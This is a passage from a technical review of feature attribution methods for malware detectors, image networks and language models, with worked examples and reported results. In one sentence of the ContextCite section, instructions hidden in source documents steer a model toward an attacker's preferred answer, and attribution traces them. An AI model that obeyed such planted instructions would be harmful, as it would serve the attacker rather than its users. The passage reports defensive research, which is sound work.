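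They distinguish two versions. *Interventional* SHAP fills hidden features with values from other files, as KernelSHAP usually does, and so can create unrealistic programs, such as one with the high entropy of a packed file and the readable text of an unpacked one. *Conditional* SHAP averages only over values that fit the visible features, and it can give credit to features that the detector never uses. For a detector that uses only a feature B, where g(B) is its output, the score of an unused feature R is

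φ_R = ½ (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)])

Suppose a detector outputs 1 for high entropy and 0 otherwise, and half of all files have high entropy. If 80% of the files with a certain text pattern have high entropy, the pattern gets a score of ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, although the detector does not use the text. With the same detector and another collection of files, where only 20% of those with the pattern have high entropy, the score becomes −0.15.

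If m features carry exactly the same information and the detector uses only one of them, conditional SHAP splits that feature's credit equally among all m, leaving it with 1/m. The scores correctly measure how much knowing each feature helps predict the detector's output, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of what the detector uses.

To test the dilution, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of features to a dataset of Windows programs. When they copied 20 features once each, the originals' total credit fell from 4.08 to 2.06 in one type of tree model, close to the predicted half. In tests with up to 100 copies, the average loss was about 45% for that type and 38% for another, where the loss varied erratically.

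The paper says it held the detectors fixed, but its explanation of the results depends on which copies the trees split on. If a tree splits on a copy, the model uses that copy as a feature, and it deserves credit. The experiment therefore shows that duplicates make attributions hard for an analyst to read, but I don't think it confirms that SHAP credits unused features.

The critique covers engineered features and tree models, so it gives no direct evidence about raw bytes. It doesn't show that gradient-based methods are better either. IG and interventional SHAP both give unused features a score of zero, and IG's path from an all-zero baseline also passes through programs that couldn't exist. IG can't be used on tree models.

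### When a network feeds a tree model

Some systems use a network to learn features and then pass them to a tree model, which blocks the gradient. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extended DeepSHAP to such combinations. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Use TreeSHAP, a fast Shapley method for trees, to score each learned feature relative to a baseline.
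2. Divide each score by the change in that learned feature from the baseline.
3. Use DeepLIFT to find how much each original input contributed to the change, and multiply by the ratio from step 2.
4. Add up the results over all the learned features, and average over many baselines.

Suppose a learned feature rises from 2 at the baseline to 5 at the input, and TreeSHAP gives it a score of 0.6, or 0.2 per unit. If a pixel accounts for 1.5 units of that rise, it gets a score of 0.3 through this feature.

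Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on a convolutional network feeding boosted trees, which together recognised handwritten zeros with 99.8% accuracy. They compared it with LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, a model-agnostic method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than these methods, which each used 100,000 samples per explanation. When the researchers removed the top 10% of positive or negative pixels, DeepSHAP did better than LIME and KernelSHAP and about as well as IME.

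Access to the models therefore saved much time but gave no clear gain over the best model-agnostic method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that KernelSHAP's weaker result may come partly from its software's default settings. They also warn that DeepSHAP doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, and suggest it for debugging more than for high-stakes decisions. Handwritten digits are small and simple, so the result would need repeating on bytecode before anyone relied on it for a malware detector.

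## What changes for transformers and large language models?

Like VulDeePecker, a large language model reads its input, whether prose or code, as a sequence of tokens. It is a transformer, a network whose attention layers pass information between tokens, and it generates text one token at a time instead of choosing a class. Attention layers interfere with gradient-based methods. When the answer is long, the user of any explanation method also has to decide which part to explain.

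### From embeddings to token scores

A token's embedding may contain thousands of numbers, so a gradient gives thousands of slopes per token, which software has to combine into one score. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe the usual ways in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The plain gradient method sums the slopes' absolute values or their squares. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

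Suppose a token's embedding is (2, −1) and the output's gradient with respect to it is (0.5, 3). The gradient's absolute values sum to 3.5 and its squares to 9.25, while gradient times input gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 3 = −2. Of these three scores, only gradient times input can be negative, so only it can show that a token counts against the output.

IG also sums its scores within each token, which preserves completeness. But as with operation codes, its path from a zero embedding to the embedding of "excellent" passes through points that don't correspond to any word. Arras and colleagues left IG and SmoothGrad out of their comparison partly because users must choose a baseline or a noise level and usually have no correct answer to tune that choice against.

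### Which part of the answer?

At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest choice is to explain the logit of the token it produced, but a word can raise that logit and those of all the alternatives equally. Arras and colleagues therefore explain the difference between two logits. In "The letters from the bank are", they would explain why "are" has a higher logit than "is". With logits of 9 and 7, the method divides the difference of 2 among the earlier tokens, and "letters" should get most of it if the model has learned the grammar. Such sentences test an attribution method against a known answer, provided the model relies on the subject of the verb.

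For a longer statement, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability that the model writes exactly that statement, given the documents, the question and the response so far. This probability is the product of the token probabilities. With three tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, it is 0.36. If removing a sentence from the documents lowers the middle probability to 0.05, the product falls to 0.036.

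Removing a source from the prompt may not reveal its influence if we keep the response so far. Suppose a model writes "She is allergic to penicillin. She should avoid amoxicillin." If we remove the allergy from her medical record, the response still mentions it, so the probability of the second sentence may hardly change. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by also tracing influence from one generated token to the next. It reports that its graphs beat a simpler scheme, row attribution, in all 40 removal tests on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. The tests used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

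### Why attention and normalisation upset the gradient

In an attention layer, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a raw score for how much the first should draw on the second. A softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

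Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. If a token's attention weights on two others are 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

Attention multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input, and gradient times input credits each factor with the whole product. If an output of 5 is the sum of two such products, 3 and 2, the values get 3 and 2 and so do the weights, so the attributions add up to 10.

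The softmax also complicates attribution. When all N raw scores are zero, it still gives every token a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. When one raw score is far above the rest, the softmax saturates too, and the weights barely respond to small changes in the scores.

Normalisation layers divide a token's activations by their overall size to keep them in a convenient range. One common type, RMSNorm, divides (3, 4) by √((9 + 16)/2), or 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). Doubling both inputs leaves the outputs unchanged, so for the first output, gradient times input gives the two inputs scores of 0.54 and −0.54. These sum to zero, although the output is 0.85. Older LRP rules had a similar problem. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bias term can absorb 99% of the relevance at such a layer, leaving almost none for the tokens.

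### How AttnLRP changes the rules

CP-LRP, a 2022 version of LRP, avoids these problems by treating the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants. In the example, the values get scores of 3 and 2, and the weights get 0. The scores sum to 5, but a token gets no credit for directing attention towards another token.

AttnLRP keeps CP-LRP's treatment of normalisation and adds two rules:

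- **Products:** the attention weight and the value each get half the relevance of their product. The values now get 1.5 and 1, and the weights get the same.
- **Softmax:** the raw score zᵢ gets zᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where sᵢ is its attention weight and Rᵢ is the relevance that weight received. This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone.

The weights 0.75 and 0.25 could come from raw scores of 1.1 and 0. The softmax rule assigns 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41, to the first score and zero to the second. The first result is negative because more attention to a value of 4 would pull the output below 5. The query and the key each receive half of the −0.41.

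Only 2.09 (2.5 − 0.41) of the original 5 continues towards the input. The softmax's hidden constant absorbs the rest, so AttnLRP's scores don't necessarily add up to the output.

The equal split also makes the scores depend on how a programmer arranges the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The three inputs score 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). IG and Shapley values with a zero baseline give each input 8 in both cases. On two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

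### How well do the new rules work?

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters. They removed tokens from the least relevant to the most relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two output curves. Higher is better:

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia, next word |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
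| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| IG | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient times input is barely better than random in this comparison, although it matched LRP exactly on ReLU networks. The comparison has no model-agnostic explainer for text because KernelSHAP required too much computation to run on the larger language models. On a vision transformer, KernelSHAP scored 4.71, well above IG's 1.54 but below AttnLRP's 6.19.

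These results call for some caution because AttnLRP's inventors ran the tests. Arras and colleagues review earlier work in which three methods for transformers (ALTI-Logit, CP-LRP and AttnLRP) each performed best in its own inventors' evaluation.

You and colleagues had no new method to promote. They fine-tuned BERT, an older and smaller language model, on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and on full reviews (IMDB). They then compared each method with leave-one-out, which is occlusion of one token at a time:

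| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

The removal score is again the gap between the two orders of removal, so higher is better. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, because CP-LRP skips that step and agrees better with leave-one-out. Skipping it helped most in the middle and later layers.

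Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for long texts, though. On full reviews, its removal score is less than half that of either LRP version. Like any occlusion method, it can give too little credit to inputs that duplicate each other, such as "dull" and "boring" in the same review. A method that credits both words would then correlate poorly with leave-one-out even though it ranks the words better. The gap between LRP and IG is harder to dismiss, since it appears in both measures and on both datasets.

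The two LRP versions also performed similarly on newer models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a language model had failed on a realistic benchmark. Altering the tokens that either version ranked highest fixed every failure, after an average of 1.7 tokens for AttnLRP and 2.0 for CP-LRP. Using the plain gradient's ranking left some failures unfixed.

### Removing sentences instead of tokens

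For a 20,000-token contract, leave-one-out needs 20,000 forward passes, each over almost the whole contract. With a common memory-saving technique, AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

Researchers first applied the standard model-agnostic explainers to classifiers built from language models, often without checking the results. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compared SHAP, LIME and Anchors on three detectors of ChatGPT-written text. One test mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT in a single document. If the detector classified the document as machine-written, the highest-scoring token should have come from a machine-written sentence. SHAP did best on faithfulness and stability, and neither LIME nor Anchors consistently beat the other. The study included no gradient-based method.

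ContextCite adapts LIME to models that answer questions from documents. It usually scores whole sentences, and it makes each altered copy of the documents by deleting each sentence with probability one half. The linear model predicts log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, where p is the probability that the language model generates a chosen statement from its original answer. Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights every altered copy equally and uses the Lasso coefficients directly as the scores.

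In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained a statement about Antarctic weather with 98 source sentences and only 32 random deletions. The Lasso can work with so few deletions if nearly all the true scores are zero, and here two sentences accounted for most of the effect. That assumption often holds for statements about particular facts, but it would fail for a sentence that sums up the tone of a whole report.

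The ContextCite paper tested its method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks: answering questions from a Wikipedia article, combining facts from several documents, and summarising news. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size, and the similarity of each sentence to the statement. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi.

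One of the two measures is how well the scores predict the effect of deleting random sets of sentences. It favours ContextCite, just as a similar test on film reviews favoured LIME. The other measure, how far the statement's probability falls without the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, is fairer. The main comparison also includes only one gradient-based method, the size of the plain gradient, which does poorly elsewhere too. The comparison therefore leaves open how AttnLRP would have done.

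In a further experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the documents, and these made the model give an attacker's preferred response, so the correct attribution was nearly known. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

### Models behind an interface

Many people can use a language model only through a hosted service that keeps the weights private, which leaves only model-agnostic explainers.

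Even these may need more access than the service provides. ContextCite requires the probability of a fixed statement under altered documents, and some interfaces return only text. A user could estimate this probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer recurs, but 100 repetitions still leave a standard error of up to five percentage points for each altered document. This is practical for yes-or-no answers but not for a paragraph, which the model may never repeat word for word.

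Another option is to explain an open model and hope that the closed one works the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this on yes-or-no questions about short passages by removing sentences and comparing the effects on different models. Every pair of models agreed less on attributions than on predictions, and the median agreement on attributions was 0.451. That median fell to 0.168 when the test removed single words instead. Removing a sentence disturbed the internal activations of different models by similar amounts (r² = 0.86), but the models agreed much less on whether it pushed the answer towards yes or no (r² = 0.20). An open model that gives the same answers as a closed one is therefore a poor guide to which words influenced the closed one.

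### Problems with the tests

Some tests of attribution methods for language models remove each token only partly, keeping more of it when its score is higher. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. If each score is the share of the token that the test keeps, the first method keeps 1.2 tokens' worth of text and the second keeps 3.3. The second will probably preserve the model's answer better, only because the model sees more. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount. Different methods still do better on different corrected tests, because some find a few tokens that are enough for the answer and others find the many tokens that contribute to it.

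*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradient-based and model-agnostic attributions are both unfaithful by design. It calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes and the model was trained on such changes. It says that gradients don't predict these effects, and that methods that alter the input make changes the model wasn't trained on. The argument is strongest against the plain gradient and against masking single words. It is weaker against ContextCite, which deletes whole sentences and so usually leaves ordinary prose.

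### Scoring features inside the model

The same methods can score quantities inside a language model instead of tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Researchers can often give a feature a name, such as "cold places", based on the text that activates it, so its score may be easier to understand than a token's.

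Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions predict what happens when someone changes these features. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences from film reviews:

1. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative sentences using the autoencoder's features.
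2. They scored the features' shares in the probe's output with SHAP, IG and gradient times input, and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences.
3. They raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the scores and these changes, once for size and once for direction.

| Probe | Scores | Correlation with size | Correlation with direction |
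|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG, gradient times input (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | IG | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three methods' scores were thus moderately related to how much a feature mattered, but hardly at all to whether it made the text more positive or more negative. The methods agreed with one another much better on the neural probe, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they have found the real causes.

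That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations don't prove that the methods explained the probe badly. SHAP calculates each feature's contribution to a linear probe's output exactly, but the experiment compares those contributions with changes in GPT-2, which may use the features differently.

Averaging probably also explains much of the failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly due to chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.50 in the test sentences and 0.52 in the background sentences. Its average score is 2 × (0.50 − 0.52) = −0.04, even though raising its activation increases the probe's output. The probe's weights, which don't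 include this difference, predicted direction much better.

Scores for individual sentences support this explanation. On the linear probe, SHAP's scores for a sentence had an average correlation with direction of 0.144 among the features active in that sentence. This is still weak, but better than the −0.311 for the averaged scores.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the affected features from others with an AUC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect, so failing to find the responsible feature doesn't mean that none was involved.

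## What can a correctly computed attribution still fail to reveal?

Even with no computing errors, an attribution can leave open how the output would respond if the input changed. Two functions of a single input t show this:

f(t) = t

g(t) = t − sin(2πt)/π

| t | f(t) | g(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Suppose the input is t = 1 and the baseline is 0. There is only one feature, so by completeness, its score must equal the whole rise in output. IG and SHAP therefore give t a score of 1 for both functions, as does occlusion. But raising t slightly above 1 increases f and lowers g.

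The plain gradient does distinguish f from g. At t = 1, the slope of f is 1, while the slope of g, 1 − 2cos(2πt), is −1. But the gradient poorly predicts the effect of larger changes. Extending g's slope in a straight line from t = 1 gives an output of 0.5 at t = 1.5, where the true output is 1.5.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which average over noisy copies of the input, can give either answer depending on the size of the noise, σ. For g at t = 1, their average score is 1 − 2exp(−2π²σ²), which is −0.90 for σ = 0.05 and 0.99 for σ = 0.5.

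### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that this problem is general. They treat reading an attribution as a test with two possible answers, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". They ask how reliably any rule can infer the correct answer from the scores.

In the example, the reader sees a score of 1 for both functions. If the reader answers "lowers" with probability q, the answer is right with probability q for g and 1 − q for f. These two probabilities always sum to 1, the same total the reader would get by guessing without the score.

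The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as IG and SHAP. When there are several features, completeness alone determines only the sum of their attributions. Linearity makes it possible to split a function such as f(x₁) + h(x₂) into parts and treat x₁ separately.

The theorems also require a moderately rich class of models. Linear models aren't rich enough, because a score of 1 at t = 1 with a zero baseline would mean that the slope is 1. But a network needs only two ReLU units to behave like g near the input. For example, the function 1.5 · ReLU(t) − 2.5 · ReLU(t − 0.8) goes from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, where its slope is −1.

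Switching to another method that meets the same axioms is unlikely to help, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that such methods tend to produce similar attributions. Moving the baseline can help. From a baseline of 0.99, IG gives about 0.01 for f and −0.01 for g, but those scores no longer account for most of the output.

The theorems prove that complete and linear methods can fail, but not how often they fail on a particular malware detector. They describe the worst case, and a trained network may seldom behave like g.

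The theorems show that a method can be complete and linear and still not reveal how the model behaves near the input. Sarpong and Commey misread them as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, even though IG is both complete and linear. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does concern conflicting requirements, but for rankings of correlated features. If two equally good models rely on different features in a correlated pair, one fixed ranking can't be faithful to both.

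As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether raising t to 1.1 raises the output, we can run the model at 1.1. A question about a whole neighbourhood takes many more queries, but even 20,000 would take only 20 seconds at 1,000 queries a second. Querying doesn't require access to the weights, so it suits an outside auditor. However, an analyst has to know which change to ask about, and often doesn't when there are half a million instructions. An attribution could still suggest which instructions to test.

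### How much does a slope reveal?

The gradient passed the test with f and g, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a negative result about it too, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of all functions that could have given the prediction and discard those that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this reduces the set's ability to fit random labels, which is a standard measure of complexity.

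If we know only that a function is differentiable, its gradient at one input is not informative. We can take any function that gives the right prediction there and bend it in a tiny region around the input until its slope matches the given gradient. Its values at the other sample points don't change, so it fits random labels as well as before. The same holds for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because the slope may come from a small ripple. SHAP values and anchors are likewise uninformative for decision trees in general.

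These explanations become informative when we know more about the model, such as a limit on its curvature or, for a tree, on its depth. For example, the slope of g never changes faster than 4π (about 12.6) per unit of t. With this limit and the slope of −1 at t = 1, we could conclude that the output keeps falling until t reaches at least 1.08. A developer could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input.

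Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are meaningless without such an assurance. This seems too strong, because trained networks are not arbitrary differentiable functions, although nobody knows how tightly training restricts them. They also judge an explanation by what it reveals about the model as a whole. That standard suits a regulator checking how a lender treats other applicants, but it is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to divide one prediction among its features.

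### One function added to every logit

Gradient-based methods often explain the logit of a single class. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that this logit can change without affecting any prediction. Suppose a detector with inputs x₁ and x₂ ignores x₂ and computes a malware logit of 3x₁ and a benign logit of x₁. At (1, 1) these logits are 3 and 1, so the probability of malware is about 88%.

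Adding 10x₂ to both logits makes them 13 and 11. This doesn't change the probabilities for any input, as in the hand-built test with features that raise every logit equally. But the gradient of the malware logit changes from (3, 0) to (3, 10), which makes x₂ look like the most important feature. Any other differentiable function could replace 10x₂, so the logit's gradient can take any form. The usual training error depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whichever function is added.

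The choice of output causes this problem, not the use of derivatives. IG, Shapley values and occlusion also give (3, 10) with a zero baseline if they explain the malware logit. LIME and KernelSHAP avoid the problem when they query probabilities.

A gradient-based method can also avoid it by explaining a probability or the difference between two logits. Here the difference is 2x₁ in both versions, so its gradient is (2, 0). *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports starting the backward pass at the softmax output and finds that the resulting maps relate more closely to the prediction. It also extends the approach to vision transformers with good results.

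Two of the earlier tests can miss this fault. Removing x₂ lowers the malware logit from 13 to 3, so a method would score well for ranking x₂ first in a removal test that measures logits. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy. Randomising the weights would change the added function and the map with it, so the method could also pass the randomisation test.

If logit gradients can take any form, it is puzzling that they so often highlight the object in a photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. The gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical of its class, and the map would make sense if the implicit model happens to resemble real images.

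They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, by training networks to have better or worse implicit models. They then removed the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. Networks trained for a better implicit model kept more of their accuracy, and the one trained for a worse model did worst. The ordinary network even kept more of its accuracy when the pixels were chosen using the better networks' gradients instead of its own. This fits the hypothesis, but it also shows that a map can do well on a removal test without coming from the network under test. One of the networks with a better implicit model was also less accurate on intact images, classifying 72.2% correctly, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network.

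Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) gives some evidence against this advice. Methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, but gradient-based and path-based methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits. This is possibly because probabilities flatten out near certainty, so a little noise can dominate their gradients. The difference between two logits doesn't flatten out like this, which makes it an attractive compromise.

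### Do large slopes mark what the network uses?

Readers of a saliency map assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with DiffROAR, a variant of ROAR. They trained one network on only the highest-ranked pixels in each image and another on only the lowest-ranked, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. If the top tenth of the pixels gives 60% accuracy and the bottom tenth gives 70%, the result is −10 points, whereas a random ranking would average zero.

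The gradients of a small network scored above zero on photographs of house numbers but were mostly no better than random on Fashion MNIST. For deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels remained, so the pixels with small gradients were more useful for classification than those with large ones.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, made the results positive on all four datasets. Part of this gain may come from smoother maps, since ROAR gives such maps better scores.

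A second experiment avoids that doubt because the relevant part of each image is known. Each BlockMNIST image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, one above the other in random order. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Even so, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

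Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage when an image's gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted it correctly. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting with an infinitely wide network.

In one task with ten inputs, one of the first five is 1 or −1, and its sign determines the label. The other nine are zero. An ordinary network classified every example correctly but had equal slopes for all five possible positions. Those slopes are correct, because a 1 in any of the five positions would change the output. Gradient times input would give all the credit to the position that holds the 1 or −1, so the leakage in this task comes from reading a slope as a contribution.

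Multiplying by the input is less likely to fix the attributions on BlockMNIST, because the meaningless pattern contains nonzero pixels. A model-agnostic explainer has an advantage here if someone groups the pixels suitably, since occlusion could then hide the whole pattern at once and show that it is unimportant. The study tested plain gradients in depth, so its results don't show that IG or LRP would fail to the same extent.

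### Why robust training helps

Real images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. Suppose, for example, that x₂ is zero in every real input. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ then give the same output on real inputs, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 5). Ordinary training does little to favour either function. Training on slightly altered inputs favours the first, because changes in x₂ don't affect its output.

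*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proves that, for very small noise, the less a network responds to changes that lead away from realistic images, the more closely its gradient follows the directions in which realistic images vary. It also proves that the best possible classifier's gradient is nonzero only on the parts of an image that distinguish the classes.

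More robustness isn't always better. Srinivas and colleagues identify regimes of weak and excessive robustness, and find that the regime affects both a network's accuracy and how closely its gradients match human perception. A close match is mainly evidence that the attributions are plausible. The cleaner maps also explain the robustly trained network rather than the one already in use.

### Inputs that never occur

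Some of these failures may not matter if they involve only unrealistic inputs. If t never falls between 1 and 1.3 in real data, the dip in g just above t = 1 won't affect any actual case. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs shouldn't affect how we judge an explanation. Their measure, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its highest-ranked features predict the model's output across real examples. It applies equally to gradient-based and model-agnostic methods and needs no known correct attribution.

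Like ROAR, AXE can't show which of two identical features the model uses. It also gives little help to someone who plans to change an input, since the change may produce a combination of feature values that the data don't contain. We also can't assume that an attribution hasn't been manipulated, because people can alter both gradient-based and model-agnostic scores while leaving a model's predictions essentially unchanged.

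## Do attributions help people predict or correct a network?

A faithful attribution can still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers test whether attributions help by giving people a task, such as spotting a faulty network or guessing a network's next prediction, and measuring how well they do.

### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) broke image networks in four ways and checked whether attribution maps exposed each fault. These checks used no human participants, but they covered both gradient-based methods and model-agnostic explainers such as LIME and KernelSHAP.

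In one experiment, researchers pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so an ideal map would give all the credit to the background. Measured by SSIM against that ideal, IG (0.70) and the plain gradient (0.62) did about as well as the model-agnostic LIME (0.59) and KernelSHAP (0.58). Two other gradient-based methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, scored below 0.08. In a second comparison every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad reached 0.98, but the standard there was partly built from each method's own map of the bare background.

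The researchers flipped one training label in ten. For every method, the attribution map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the correct label, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99. This isn't surprising, because a network can rely on the same pixels whether it has learned to label the picture a dog or a bird.

**Re-initialised layers.** Guided Backprop, DeconvNet and some versions of LRP barely responded when the upper layers lost their training, as in the weight-randomisation test.

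When a network trained on digits was given pictures of clothing, its gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 with those of a network trained on clothing, although their rank correlation was almost zero. LIME and KernelSHAP gave less similar maps (0.46 and 0.41), but both scores rose to 0.72 when the network given unfamiliar inputs was one trained on birds and dogs. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss that a network hadn't been trained on the kind of image it was given.

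### What the testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% of the participants had some experience of machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

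The testers rejected a network with a re-initialised top layer, one trained on random labels, and one tested on breeds absent from its training data. They based these decisions mainly on the wrong breed predictions and seldom on the attribution maps.

Misleading backgrounds are a better test of the maps, since a network can name the right breed for a bad reason. The average ratings were:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
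|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Trained on misleading backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the testers marked the faulty network down by 1.5 to 1.8 points, although some still recommended it. With IG, they rated it slightly higher than the sound one. IG had come closer than the plain gradient to the ideal map in the computational check, so a good score on that check did not lead to good decisions. The study had no group without maps, so it is hard to say how much even SmoothGrad helped.

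The testers never saw LIME or SHAP explanations, partly because Adebayo and colleagues grouped both with methods that approximate the gradient. That grouping is doubtful for KernelSHAP, which measures contributions and so has more in common with IG. The researchers also acknowledge that people who know dog breeds can check the labels themselves, and that testers might use the maps more in a field they know nothing about.

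### Which explanations people prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (NeurIPS 2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed crowd workers two explanations of the same prediction and asked which was better. They collected 4,970 valid answers from 455 people. One of the explanations showed the training examples that most resembled the input in the network's last convolutional layer, so it was not an attribution.

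This is how often people chose each explanation when it was one of the two on offer:

| Explanation | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Anchors | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Saliency map | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |

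The nearest training examples did better than LIME on everything except text. For tweets, the examples could seem unrelated to the input, whereas LIME marked words as positive or negative in a way that usually matched intuition.

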